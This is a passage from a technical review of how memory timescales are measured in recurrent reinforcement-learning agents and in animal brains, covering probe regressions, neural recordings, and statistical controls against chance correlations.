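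The baseline for past position is weaker because replacing the memory with one from another run removes everything specific to the episode, including what the agent's current input reveals. At step 100, for example, the agent was at the starting point 100 steps earlier, and its current input gives its position relative to that point. A decoder could get this case right without any memory of the route.

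The decoder was less accurate for past positions on detours, where the agent had wandered off and come back, than for other past positions. The agent's memory therefore depends on what happened as well as how long ago it happened, so a single forgetting rate cannot describe it.

Wijmans and colleagues used a window ablation to test how much history the agent needs, rebuilding its memory at every step from only the last k observations, starting from zeros. With k = 1, success was close to 0%. Performance improved until k was about 1,000 steps, during which the agent travels 89 metres on average. The agent's actions therefore depend on much more of the past than the 256 steps over which the researchers decoded its position.

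The agent had never been trained with truncated memory, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar conditions. Wijmans and colleagues also trained new agents with a fixed memory limit, and these did better than the original agent under the same limit. Even with 256 steps, the longest limit that was practical to train, the new agents did not match one with unlimited memory. The useful memory therefore extends beyond 256 steps, but 1,000 steps is only a rough estimate of its length.

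They also transferred an agent's final memory to a second agent trained to start from such a memory and make the same journey. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or one from an untrained network, were about 13 points less efficient than those given the first agent's memory, so the stored information accounts for roughly 60% of the 22-point gain. Because the second agent learned to use the memory, this experiment shows that the memory contains useful spatial information. The drone transplant instead tests how a memory affects the network that normally uses it.

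### Comparing two memory designs

Researchers can also use probe scores to compare architectures. Penzkofer and colleagues compared CORA, whose memory follows a fixed mathematical rule, with an agent that uses Mamba2, a trained recurrent memory. Both agents had to remember whether the object at the start was a ball or a key. For five trained models of each design, a linear classifier predicted the object from the hidden state at the end of each episode, using 80% of 1,000 episodes for fitting and 20% for scoring.

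CORA's accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 51.6% for always guessing the more common object. Mamba2's accuracy is listed as 80.2% in the paper's text but 79.3% in its results table, and the table's figure matches the 19.5-point difference in the abstract. Accuracy varied widely across the Mamba2 models, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points.

This difference may reflect how well the agents learned the task more than how the two designs store information. CORA's average return was 95.7% and Mamba2's was 76.0%, so each probe's accuracy is just over 3 points above the agent's return. By the end of an episode, the agent has usually reached one of the two objects. If that object is in view, a probe can identify it from the latest observation, and it will be the correct one whenever the agent chose correctly. Probing halfway down the corridor, where neither object is visible, would test memory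 more directly.

### Quantities that the agent has to compute

*Deep reinforcement learning trains agents to track odor plumes with active sensing* (Hu, Abe and colleagues, 2025) studies odour-tracking agents that need the true wind direction, which is neither a past input nor an average of past inputs. A moving agent feels the wind combined with the airflow from its own motion, so the direction it feels changes when it turns or speeds up. The agents also receive the angle of optic flow, the apparent movement of the surroundings.

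Hu and colleagues report that the agents combine these two signals over time to compute the true wind direction. Agents given the true direction mostly flew at top speed. The others flew more slowly and changed speed more often, which is consistent with using movement to improve their estimate. The conference abstract gives no probe score, so we cannot tell from it how accurately the hidden state represents the wind. A fit to average odour would not detect this computation.

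A linear probe can also miss the answer to a task even when the hidden state contains everything needed to work it out. In *ALER*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) built T-mazes in which markers along the corridor can reverse the meaning of the cue. An agent can update its answer at each marker, or store the original cue and the reversals separately and combine them at the junction.

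Suppose one unit stores the cue as +1 or −1, another stores whether the cue has been reversed, also as +1 or −1, and reversals happen half the time. The correct turn is the product of the two, which is uncorrelated with either. A linear probe would have an R² of 1 for the cue and 0 for the correct turn, although a nonlinear output layer could choose correctly every time.

### Fixed lags, beliefs and window lengths compared

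These methods can give very different results for the same memory. Take a unit that stores a T-maze cue perfectly. The cue is +1 or −1 at the first step, the next 49 inputs are 0, and the unit keeps the cue's value throughout. Fits to all 50 steps give:

| History variable | R² |
|---|---|
| Input k steps ago, for any k from 0 to 49 | 0.02 |
| Exponential average, span 10 | 0.20 |
| Exponential average, span 100 | 0.92 |
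| The cue itself | 1.00 |

At a fixed lag of k steps, the probe's target is almost always an empty input, because only one step in 50 comes exactly k steps after the cue. The window fit keeps improving as the span grows, without peaking, because the unit does not forget. A probe for the belief about the treasure's location recovers the memory perfectly, because here the belief depends only on the cue.

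Probing for inputs at fixed lags works best when the same kind of input arrives at every step and its age matters. It can reveal a memory of inputs of one particular age, or a gap in the agent's memory of the past, which an average would blur. But it can miss a stored average, because the average may contain little information about any single input. Fitting across window lengths detects that average and gives a rough timescale for it. It also requires no model of the environment, whereas a belief probe requires one detailed enough to calculate the ideal belief.

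Belief probes can find memories that do not fade with age or that change as the agent moves. This flexibility matters for CORA, whose memory keeps 95% of its content at each step, equivalent to a span of 39, but also transforms that content to mark how old it is. A fit to ordinary averages could therefore do badly even though the memory fades at a fixed exponential rate. The filters of Zhao and colleagues present the same difficulty because they rearrange stored evidence to follow changes in the world.

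A probe can score well on beliefs even when the agent's memory is short, if recent observations are enough to approximate the belief. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes a test for this in language models that read sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The experimenter compares ordinary sequences with sequences that preserve only short-range correlations. If the model tracks only a belief based on the last few symbols, a probe should decode the full belief equally well from both.

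Fixed-lag probes would be a useful check on the odour agents' 47-step encounter window. An experimenter could test whether a probe can tell from the hidden state if a whiff began 20, 30 or 40 steps ago, and compare its scores with those from the agent's current observation and from a simulated unit with a short memory. A higher score from the trained network would be evidence that it retains old encounters, which the best-fitting average cannot establish by itself. Probing for beliefs would take more work, because the experimenter would have to calculate the probability of every possible source location from the history of odour and wind.

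## The same regression applied to brains

Neuroscientists use a similar procedure on animals, usually with reward instead of odour, and assign each neuron or brain region the timescale that fits best. Fitting neurons one at a time can show whether a memory has one timescale or many, which a single fit to a whole agent cannot show.

The average usually takes the form of a learning rule. After each trial, the estimated chance of reward moves towards the outcome (1 for a reward, 0 otherwise) by a fraction α of the difference between them, where α is the learning rate. This is an exponential average with a span of 2/α − 1 trials, so a learning rate of 0.5 gives a span of 3 trials and a rate of 0.2 gives a span of 9.

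### Dopamine in three regions of the rat striatum

The closest counterpart to the odour agents' fit curves comes from Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*. They measured the release of dopamine, a chemical signal involved in learning from reward, in three regions of the rat striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps control action. The rats poked their noses into ports, and some pokes produced the click of a food dispenser. The chance of reward shifted without warning between 10% and 90%.

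The history variable was a reward rate that rises by 1 with every reward and then decays with a time constant τ. Mohebi and colleagues varied τ from 1 to 2,500 seconds. For each value, they correlated the reward rate with the height of the dopamine peak in the second after each rewarded poke.

The researchers looked for the strongest negative correlation because dopamine peaks are thought to signal the difference between received and expected reward. A click evokes less dopamine when the rat has recently earned many rewards. The fit therefore estimates the memory behind the rat's expectation, and the dopamine signal does not have to store the average.

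The best τ was shortest in the dorsolateral striatum, longer in the dorsomedial striatum and longest in the ventral striatum. A separate experiment with new rats gave the same order. Tones signalled a possible reward after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds, and as the delay increased, the dopamine response to the tone shrank fastest in the dorsolateral striatum. Dopamine also fluctuated fastest there when the rats were not performing a task. This agreement makes it unlikely that the order is an artefact of the reward-history fit.

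The individual values of τ are less certain than their order. Each optical fibre collects light from many dopamine-releasing nerve fibres, so a region's best τ may blend several timescales. The search range also extends to about 42 minutes, and slow drift in the recording can resemble an average that long.

### Learning rates across the human brain

In *Simultaneous representation of a spectrum of dynamically changing value estimates*, Meder, Kolling and colleagues (2017) looked for different timescales within a single brain region. They used brain scans of 17 people who repeatedly chose between two options with hidden reward probabilities. For 60 trials, one option paid off 75% of the time and the other 25%. In a volatile phase, the probabilities were 80% and 20% and swapped every 20 trials.

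Meder and colleagues fitted the activity of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, with history variables computed at 30 learning rates from 0.01 to 0.99. They spaced the rates so that neighbouring variables were equally correlated, which avoids testing many nearly identical windows. These rates correspond to spans of about 1 to 199 trials. The longest averages are hard to test in such a short experiment because, at a learning rate of 0.01, the starting value still has a weight of 55% after 60 trials.

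The best-fitting learning rate varied widely among voxels in both the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in deciding when to change behaviour, and the inferior parietal lobule. A voxel's position explained 10% of the variance in its best rate in the cingulate region and 12% to 18% in the parietal one, compared with less than 1% when the researchers shuffled the positions. But neighbouring voxels tend to have similar activity, and shuffling removes that similarity too, so spatially smooth noise could produce part of the difference. Learning rates in the cingulate region also tended to increase towards the front of the brain across participants. Smooth noise would not produce a trend in the same direction across participants, but the evidence for this trend is weak (p = 0.045).

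The best-fitting rates were higher in the volatile phase, by an average of about five places on the 30-step scale in the cingulate region and four in the parietal one. Faster forgetting makes sense when old outcomes soon become irrelevant. But a shift in the best fit does not prove that the memory changed. If the true memory is not exactly exponential, a change in how the outcomes fluctuate can also shift the best fit, as it did for a plain average fitted to an exponential memory. The ventral striatum offers some evidence against this explanation, because its best-fitting rates for prediction errors did not change between phases over the same outcomes.

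The selection rule is also unclear. The main text describes the best rate as the one that explained the most variance, but the methods section describes it as the one with the highest regression weight. Both rules select the same rate where activity rises with expected reward. Where activity falls with expected reward, every weight is negative, so the highest weight is the one closest to zero, and it usually belongs to the rate that fits worst. The difference matters unless Meder and colleagues compared the weights by absolute value.

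Earlier recordings from macaques, which Meder and colleagues cite, found neurons with different reward-memory time constants in the same region. For about half of the neurons with a reward memory, two exponentials fit better than one, so a single neuron may have more than one timescale. Neurons recorded at the same time had unrelated time constants, which is evidence against one shared timescale that drifts from day to day.

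### Single neurons in mouse cortex

The most detailed evidence about individual neurons comes from *Exponential history integration with diverse temporal scales in retrosplenial cortex* (Danskin, Hattori and colleagues, 2023). Thirsty mice chose between a left and a right spout, one of which was more likely to give water, and the better side switched every 60 to 80 trials. The researchers imaged neurons in five areas of the cortex and averaged each neuron's activity over the two seconds before the mouse could respond.

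Each neuron had its own encoding fit:

A_t = β · Σ x_{t−i} e^{−(i−1)/τ} + β_C C_t + β_0

Here x is 1 for a rewarded left choice, −1 for a rewarded right choice and 0 for an unrewarded one, and the sum covers the last 15 trials. C_t is the choice the mouse is about to make. The regression includes it so that activity preparing the next lick is not counted as memory of past rewards. The odour agents need a similar correction for their movements.

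Danskin and colleagues estimated τ for neurons with a significant effect of reward history in both halves of a session. The last column converts the median τ to a span:

| Area | Median τ (trials) | Equivalent span (trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrosplenial cortex | 2.70 | 5.5 |
| Posterior premotor cortex | 1.77 | 3.6 |
| Primary somatosensory cortex | 1.72 | 3.5 |
| Posterior parietal cortex | 1.71 | 3.5 |
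| Anterior lateral motor cortex | 1.30 | 2.7 |

A trial lasts roughly nine seconds, so the median retrosplenial time constant is about 25 seconds. Time constants varied more among neurons within an area than between areas. Three example neurons from one retrosplenial session had time constants of 0.81, 1.45 and 4.35 trials.

Some of this spread is estimation error. To measure how much, Danskin and colleagues fitted each half of a session separately. A neuron's two estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.42, compared with about zero after shuffling the trials, so the differences between neurons are partly real. By the standard formula for combining two half-tests, this correlation implies a reliability of about 0.59 for the whole session. Around 40% of the variation in the estimates may therefore be noise or change within the session.

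The method also captures some kinds of memory better than others. A neuron that responds mainly to the reward of three trials ago, and barely to more recent ones, fits a decaying exponential badly and may drop out of the sample. Any τ far above 15 trials gives nearly equal weights to all 15 trials, so long and very long memories produce nearly the same fit.

### Exponential neurons and hyperbolic behaviour

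Danskin and colleagues then fitted the same kind of model to the mice's choices. An exponential decay described single neurons better in all five areas, but a hyperbolic decay, with weights of 1/(1 + (i − 1)/τ), described the choices better. A hyperbolic memory drops quickly at first and then has a long tail.

A sum of fast and slow exponentials has a shape similar to a hyperbolic curve. The researchers drew time constants at random from the recorded neurons and fitted a weighted sum of exponential averages with those time constants to the choices. Fewer than ten time constants were enough to match the hyperbolic model, and draws from the retrosplenial cortex needed the fewest. The calculation assumes noise-free averages, so it would take more real neurons to achieve the same match.

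Behaviour alone favours the hyperbolic model only slightly, by a median of 0.0047 units of log-likelihood per trial, or about 3 units over 600 trials. Hyperbolic and exponential weightings are hard to tell apart. Suppose a memory gives the reward from i trials ago a weight of 1/i, over 15 trials with uncorrelated outcomes. The best single exponential has a span of about 5.4 trials and an R² of 0.95. But the reward from ten trials ago has 10% of the newest reward's weight in the true memory and only about 3% in the fit. For the reward from 15 trials ago, the weights are about 7% and 0.5%. A fit curve can therefore have a high, well-defined peak and still miss most of the influence of older events.

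The long tail could also arise if mice tend to repeat earlier choices whether or not those choices earned a reward. Danskin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this habit from memory of outcomes in their data.

In a further experiment, they used light to switch off one area at a time on 15% of trials, from the start of the trial until the mouse chose. Switching off the retrosplenial cortex made choices depend less on past rewards, while switching off the parietal or premotor area had no significant effect on that dependence. When the areas were compared directly, the reduction for the retrosplenial cortex was significantly greater than for the parietal area (p = 0.04) but not for the premotor area (p = 0.24). On a separate measure, how often mice repeated a rewarded choice, the retrosplenial cortex differed from both.

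This is evidence that the retrosplenial cortex contributes to the use of reward history. The effect of silencing it was clearest for the most recent rewards. The result does not show that the slow neurons matter most, because the light silenced fast and slow neurons together.

### Noise and the height of the curve

An artificial unit given the same inputs from the same starting state always has the same activity. A neuron does not, and its random variation limits R² even if the experimenter finds exactly the right history variable. If the history accounts for a variance of V_h in the neuron's activity and noise adds V_n, the highest possible R² is

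V_h / (V_h + V_n)

Suppose a neuron fires five spikes on average in the counting period, and the expected count varies with recent reward, with a standard deviation of 1. If the spikes follow a Poisson process, the noise variance is about 5, so the best possible R² is 1/6, or 0.17. The odour agents' R² of 0.9 for concentration and a neuron's R² of 0.17 could therefore reflect equally accurate averages.

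Independent noise leaves the true peak in place but makes it much harder to find. This table gives the approximate number of trials needed to distinguish the true span from one twice as long, assuming uncorrelated inputs and independent noise. The two spans count as distinguishable when the expected difference in log-likelihood reaches 1.92, the usual threshold for a 95% confidence interval.

| R² at the true span | Trials needed |
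|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.17 | 175 |
| 0.05 | 660 |

The mice usually completed more than 600 trials per session. For a neuron with a peak R² of 0.05, even that many trials are barely enough to rule out a twofold error in the estimate. This helps explain why estimates from half a session agree only moderately.

Averaging over neurons reduces independent noise. Averaging twenty neurons like the one above, all carrying the same signal, would raise the limit from 0.17 to 0.80. But if the neurons have different timescales, the average blends them. Brain scans and optical fibres pool many cells in this way, so recordings with less noise may also hide the spread of timescales.

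An experimenter can estimate the noise limit by repeating a stimulus and measuring how much of the activity recurs. This works for odour pulses but less well for reward history, because an animal that makes its own choices rarely produces the same sequence twice. Comparing two halves of a session, as Danskin and colleagues did, tests the stability of τ but does not give the limit on R².

The measuring instrument can also make a neuron appear to have memory. The fluorescent calcium indicators used in many of these studies keep glowing after a neuron has fired. Suppose a neuron responds only to the current odour, and the indicator fades with a time constant of 0.4 seconds. At the odour agents' rate of 25 steps per second, the fit curve of the raw signal would peak at a span of about 20, although the neuron has no memory. Danskin and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating spikes from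 the fluorescence. The time constants they studied were also many seconds long, so the indicator's slow fading mattered less than it would in a study of rapid odour tracking.

Experimenters can also measure far less of a brain than of an artificial network. Singh and colleagues could record all 64 units of an agent and read the weights between them, so they could check the regression against timescales from the recurrence Jacobian. Danskin and colleagues imaged one area in one hemisphere per session and could not see how the cells were connected. A decoding fit to such a sample depends heavily on which cells it includes. An encoding fit to one cell does not depend on the others, but it still cannot show whether the cell maintains the average itself or receives it from elsewhere.

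Some methods estimate timescales without any history variable. *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* (2020) reviews studies that measured how quickly each neuron's activity fluctuated while the animal waited for a task to begin. It reports that prefrontal neurons with longer timescales carried more information about the value of the option the animal chose. Like the Jacobian analysis, this measure does not identify what the neuron remembers.

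### Odour memory in mice, locusts and flies

Recordings during natural odour plumes have mostly tested how well neurons follow the current odour, which corresponds to the left end of the fit curve. In *Plume Dynamics Structure the Spatiotemporal Activity of Mitral/Tufted Cell Networks*, Lewis, Xu and colleagues (2021) released ten-second plumes 13 cm upwind of mice and measured the odour within 4 mm of the nostril while imaging the olfactory bulb, the first stage of odour processing in the brain. Part of the activity followed the concentration, more closely in faster air, where odour arrived in separate, stronger whiffs. The quality of the fit therefore depended on the plume as well as the animal.

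Lewis and colleagues also point out that an animal that only averaged concentration across whiffs would search far more slowly than mice do. This is evidence against a long concentration average as the main guide to search, but not against a short one like the 0.3-second average in the odour agents.

A later study, *The spiking output of the mouse olfactory bulb encodes large-scale temporal features* (Lewis, Suarez and colleagues, 2024), recorded individual cells and found that single cells followed the concentration only weakly. But about 20 cells together were enough to tell whether odour was present throughout a plume. So a population can carry good information even when the R² for each cell is low, as the noise calculation suggests.

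Odour signals can persist for much longer than a whiff. *Conserved post-odor dynamics in the olfactory systems of mice and locusts* (2026) used a linear classifier to identify odours from neural activity after the odours ended. In locusts, accuracy fell to about 40% but for most odours stayed above chance for the full 20 seconds before the next trial. These 20 seconds are not directly comparable with a best-fitting window, because identifying the last odour is a different task from estimating its average concentration.

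Flies are the closest parallel to the artificial agents. *Elementary sensory-motor transformations underlying olfactory navigation in walking fruit-flies* (Álvarez-Salvado, Licata and colleagues, 2018) reports that flies run upwind during an odour and search locally after it ends, much like the agents' tracking and recovering phases. *Temporal novelty detection and multiple timescale integration drive Drosophila orientation dynamics* (Jayaram, Sehdev and colleagues, 2023) attributes the flies' turns partly to integration of odour over several timescales.

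Kathman, Lanz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural dynamics for working memory and evidence integration during olfactory navigation*, imaged a group of neurons in the fan-shaped body, a part of the fly brain involved in navigation. Odour produced a bump of activity that could last several seconds after the odour ended, while the fly kept moving in the direction it had taken during the odour. In a virtual plume, the bump grew slowly over successive odour encounters. Silencing these neurons made flies worse at integrating encounters and at maintaining an upwind heading.

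This activity combines a sum over encounters with a stored direction. The growing bump resembles the odour agents' average of encounters and makes it plausible that a real plume tracker has a memory of several seconds. A regression on average odour could detect the growth but would miss the direction.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of a Flow-Assisted Casting Strategy for Olfactory Navigation*, cite these recordings as confirmation that the best memory length for odour search matches the typical gap between detections. Their simulated agents almost never succeeded when trained on histories shorter than about six steps. Success peaked at about ten steps and then slowly declined. The persistent activity recorded in flies is consistent with a best length but does not establish one. Silencing shows that losing the memory is harmful, but not that a longer memory would be worse,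 which a best length also requires. A direct test would lengthen and shorten the flies' memory, or vary the gaps in the plume and check whether the memory's timescale changes with them.

Flies may also rely on spatial memory that no average of past odour would capture. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (Siliciano, Minni et al., 2026) describes flies that follow the edge of a virtual odour corridor. They leave the corridor with rapid counter-turns, then head directly back to its edge. Two flies with the same recent odour history could be on opposite sides of the corridor and need to turn in opposite directions to return.

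### What a spread means for a single peak

Studies that fit individual cells generally find a spread of timescales. According to *A reservoir of timescales emerges in recurrent circuits with heterogeneous neural assemblies* (2023), the timescales of neurons in the same local circuit can range from milliseconds to minutes. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, *Intrinsic persistent firing in CA1 encodes elapsed time across behaviorally relevant scales* (2025) found cells whose firing decayed exponentially, with short time constants more common than long ones. The sample was too small to establish the exact distribution. A population with both fast and slow cells can preserve the timing of past events, because a recent event affects both types while an old one affects mainly the slow cells.

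A reward memory can be a timer that resets at each reward instead of an average over past rewards. In *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions* (2025), mice decided when to leave a reward site, and their behaviour and striatal activity tracked the time since the latest reward. Such a timer keeps no information about earlier rewards, whereas an exponential average adds them up. The two are easy to confuse when rewards are rare, because the average then mostly reflects how long ago the last reward came.

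If an artificial agent's units have a similar spread of timescales, one peak fitted to the whole hidden state is a compromise between them, as in the two-unit example. The odour agents' Jacobians suggest such a spread, so the peaks at 9 and 47 steps may reflect different mixtures of the same timescales rather than two separate memories.

This would be easier to investigate in the agents than in a brain because all 64 units are available without recording noise. An experimenter could repeat Danskin and colleagues' analysis by fitting each unit separately, including the agent's current movement in the regression, and comparing the best windows from two sets of episodes. Since units may blend several timescales, it would also be useful to fit two exponentials to each one.

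## How a good fit can arise by chance

Fitting 64 units at a hundred window lengths takes 6,400 regressions, and some of them would fit well even if the units had nothing to do with odour. The usual statistics understate this risk because hidden states and running averages both change slowly. If two unrelated signals each drift up or down only a few times in an episode, they will often correlate by chance.

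### Chance R² and window length

Suppose a hidden unit's activity has a correlation of φ between successive steps, a history variable has a correlation of μ, and both correlations fade exponentially with the lag. If the two signals are unrelated, their expected R² over T steps is about

R² ≈ (1 + φμ) / ((1 − φμ)·T)

Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, express this result, which dates from 1935, as an effective number of samples, 1/R². If either signal is uncorrelated over time, φμ is zero and the effective number is T. Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* that the standard significance test is still valid in this case.

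A full-length odour episode has 300 steps. For an exponential average of uncorrelated input with span s, μ is (s − 1)/(s + 1). If φ is 0.9, then at a span of 8, φμ is 0.7 and the expected R² is 1.7/(0.3 × 300), or 0.019. At a span of 47, the expected R² is 0.045. The 300 steps are therefore equivalent to about 53 independent samples at a span of 8 and 22 at a span of 47.

| Span of the average | 1 | 8 | 20 | 47 | 100 |
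|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, one episode, uncorrelated input | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| One unit, one episode, input with ρ = 0.9 | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| 64 units, 50 episodes, uncorrelated input | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.068 |

The R² expected by chance rises with window length because averages over longer windows are smoother. If the input varies slowly, this R² is higher at every window length but rises less as the window grows, because even the current input is smooth.

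Individual fits vary widely around these averages. At a span of 47, about one unrelated unit in twenty would have an R² above 0.17 in a single episode, and the best of 64 independent units would typically reach nearly 0.3. These figures are based on a normal approximation to the correlation's distribution. Ernst and Huang (2023) study the exact distribution for two unrelated signals of this kind in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation*.

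The upward tilt can move a peak when the real effect is weak. Suppose 5% of a unit's variance comes from an average with a span of 8, and the rest is unrelated activity with φ = 0.9. If the experimenter fits and scores the regression on one episode of uncorrelated input, the expected curve peaks at a span of about 17. With 50 episodes, it peaks very close to 8.

Decoding fits are more vulnerable because each unit adds to the fit by chance. In a single episode, 64 unrelated units with φ = 0.9 would give an R² of roughly 0.6 for an average with a span of 8 and roughly 0.9 for one with a span of 47. With 50 episodes, these values fall to those in the table's bottom row. So if the regression covered dozens of episodes, this kind of chance fit cannot explain the odour agents' R² of 0.90 for concentration and 0.59 for encounters.

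Scoring on held-out episodes reverses the bias towards long windows. The weights that fit by chance now add error, so an unrelated variable's expected R² is about as far below zero as it was above zero on the fitting data. This error lowers R² more for long windows than for short ones, which biases a held-out curve slightly towards short windows. More fitting episodes or a ridge penalty will reduce this bias.

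### False signals in unrelated recordings

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they searched for action values in the brain. An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular action, and researchers usually estimate it as an exponential average of the past rewards from that action. Several studies had regressed the activity of striatal neurons on the values of two actions and reported that 10% to 40% of the neurons represented one of those values.

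In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) applied the same analysis after pairing each neuron with action values from unrelated simulated sessions, which the neuron could not have represented. With two tests at the 5% level, slightly under 10% of neurons should have passed by chance.

| Neurons | Share that passed as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated, with randomly drifting firing rates | 42% |
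| Monkey motor cortex | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Rat basal ganglia | 43% |

Doubling the length of the simulated experiment did not reduce false positives. When a firing rate drifts without returning to a fixed level, longer recordings make false positives more common, because the standard test assumes that trials are independent and lowers its threshold for significance as trials are added.

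Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's fit to the action values from its own session with its fits to those from other sessions. In the basal ganglia recordings, this reduced the share of neurons that appeared to represent action values from 32% to 3.6%. Two tests at the 1% level would give about 2% by chance. The stricter test also misses more real signals than the standard test, detecting 29% rather than 42% of simulated neurons that did represent action values.

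Some of the researchers whose earlier results were in question responded by reanalyzing their own recordings. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) used four tests that allow for slow signals, including the comparison between sessions. With three of the tests, they found more action-value neurons than chance predicts in every rat brain area they examined except the dorsolateral striatum. With the comparison between sessions, they found fewer, but still significantly more than chance predicts in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

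Shin and colleagues argue that this comparison was too strict for their experiment. Their sessions all used the same four pairs of reward probabilities, in blocks of about 40 trials, and the better side switched at every new block. As a result, the action values from two sessions were often strongly correlated, so the activity of a real action-value neuron could also fit the action values from the wrong session well.

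Two of their other tests scramble the timing of the neural activity but preserve how strongly it fluctuates at each frequency. These tests passed a check on simulated neurons whose activity varied around a stable level, but similar tests have failed on simulated neurons whose activity drifts. The comparison between sessions is therefore the most convincing part of the reply, because any strictness in that test makes a signal harder to find.

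### Tests for slow signals

*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) simulated ten drifting neurons over 200 trials and used them to predict an unrelated variable. The standard test gave a significant result in all 1,000 simulations. The same error can link brain activity to almost anything that changes slowly. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 demonstration by the neuroscientist Guido Meijer, in which 70% of recorded mouse neurons correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

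Holding out data from the same session doesn't solve the problem, because a chance match between two slow drifts can continue into the held-out part. Harris counted how often unrelated neurons appeared to improve held-out predictions:

| Held-out trials | Variable that switches between two values | Continuously drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks of successive trials | 54% | 92% |
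| Only trials after the fitting data | 1% | 61% |

The last of these designs resembles the split that Simmons-Edler and colleagues used for their foraging agent.

Harris recommends two tests. If the experimenter generated one of the signals at random, they can generate many more sequences by the same rule, which he calls pseudosessions, and check whether the neural activity predicts the real sequence unusually well. If the experimenter controlled neither signal, they can shuffle whole sessions instead, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did. This requires at least five sessions, which can be paired in 120 ways.

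With only one recording, an experimenter can shift one signal in time and see whether the fit gets worse. In *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, Yuan and Shou (2024) prove that a version of this test is valid if one of the signals is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties do not change over time. They trim both ends of the data so that the shifted signals still overlap fully, then try every shift of up to r steps in either direction. If B of these shifts, including the zero shift, give a fit at least as good as that of the unshifted data, the p-value is B/(r + 1).

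Shift tests are poorly suited to odour episodes because the signals are not stationary. Concentration tends to rise as the agent nears the source, and a running average that starts at zero takes time to settle. Pseudosessions are also difficult, because the agent's movements affect what it smells. Shuffling whole episodes is much easier, since a simulation can produce hundreds of independent ones.

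The shuffled fits also give a chance curve to compare with the real one. For an artificial agent, this comparison is more useful than a p-value. Odour is one of the network's inputs, so we learn very little from rejecting complete independence between odour and hidden state.

### Control tasks and what replaced them

Researchers studying language models developed their own controls, at first because they worried that a probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For their control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

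| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe's extra 0.1 points of accuracy therefore don't show that the model contains better information. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but more selective on the second.

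Later work questioned whether the control isolates the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74% on a control task of this type. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although another experiment suggested otherwise. A representation that identifies each word makes random word labels easier to learn, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), proposed measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the representation. This measure accounts for the effort needed to extract the information as well as the final accuracy.

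*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, but recent studies increasingly use controls chosen to rule out a specific alternative explanation. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on a benchmark, requires two controls. One uses random labels, and the other is the best classifier that can be built using only superficial differences between the two sets of test items.

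Comparing a probe with one fitted to random labels cannot show whether training put the information in the hidden state. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a network that designs molecules and could read many chemical properties from its internal state. Probes on an untrained network of the same design did essentially as well, differing by less than 0.005 on the score that rates a molecule's suitability as a drug. The information came from the network's structure and its description of the atoms, which a comparison with shuffled labels would not have revealed.

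*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper recommends applying the same analysis to many randomised copies of a network and counting how many match the trained network's score. With B copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to make a p-value below 0.05 possible.

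The spread of the control scores matters as well as their average. A gain of 0.05 over the average control is weak evidence if controls often differ from one another by 0.1. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares each result with the spread of its own controls, because its two kinds of control differed more in spread than in average score.

For sequences, the control must preserve slow changes in the target. Shuffling individual time steps removes the target's correlation over time, so in the single-unit example at a span of 47, the chance level would appear to be 0.003 instead of 0.045. *Refit the Probe* (2026) avoids this by swapping whole sequences of labels. When it probed sequence models for whether a running count was odd or even, control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored almost 100%. Neuroscientists developed essentially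 the same test by shuffling sessions.

### Current input, position and elapsed time

A probe can also fit well on every new episode without showing that the agent remembers anything. The history variable may correlate with the current input, the agent's position or the time since the episode began, and the hidden state may reflect one of these instead. More data will not remove this confound because the correlation also holds in new episodes.

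Current input is the simplest case. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.9, the current odour by itself predicted an average with a span of 8 with an R² of 0.77. Adding the suspected confounds to the regression shows how much the hidden state contributes beyond them:

gain = R²(confounds and hidden state) − R²(confounds alone)

Dividing the gain by 1 − R²(confounds alone) gives the share of the remaining variance that the hidden state explains. If R² rises from 0.77 to 0.90, the gain is 0.13, a little over half of the 0.23 that the current odour leaves unexplained.

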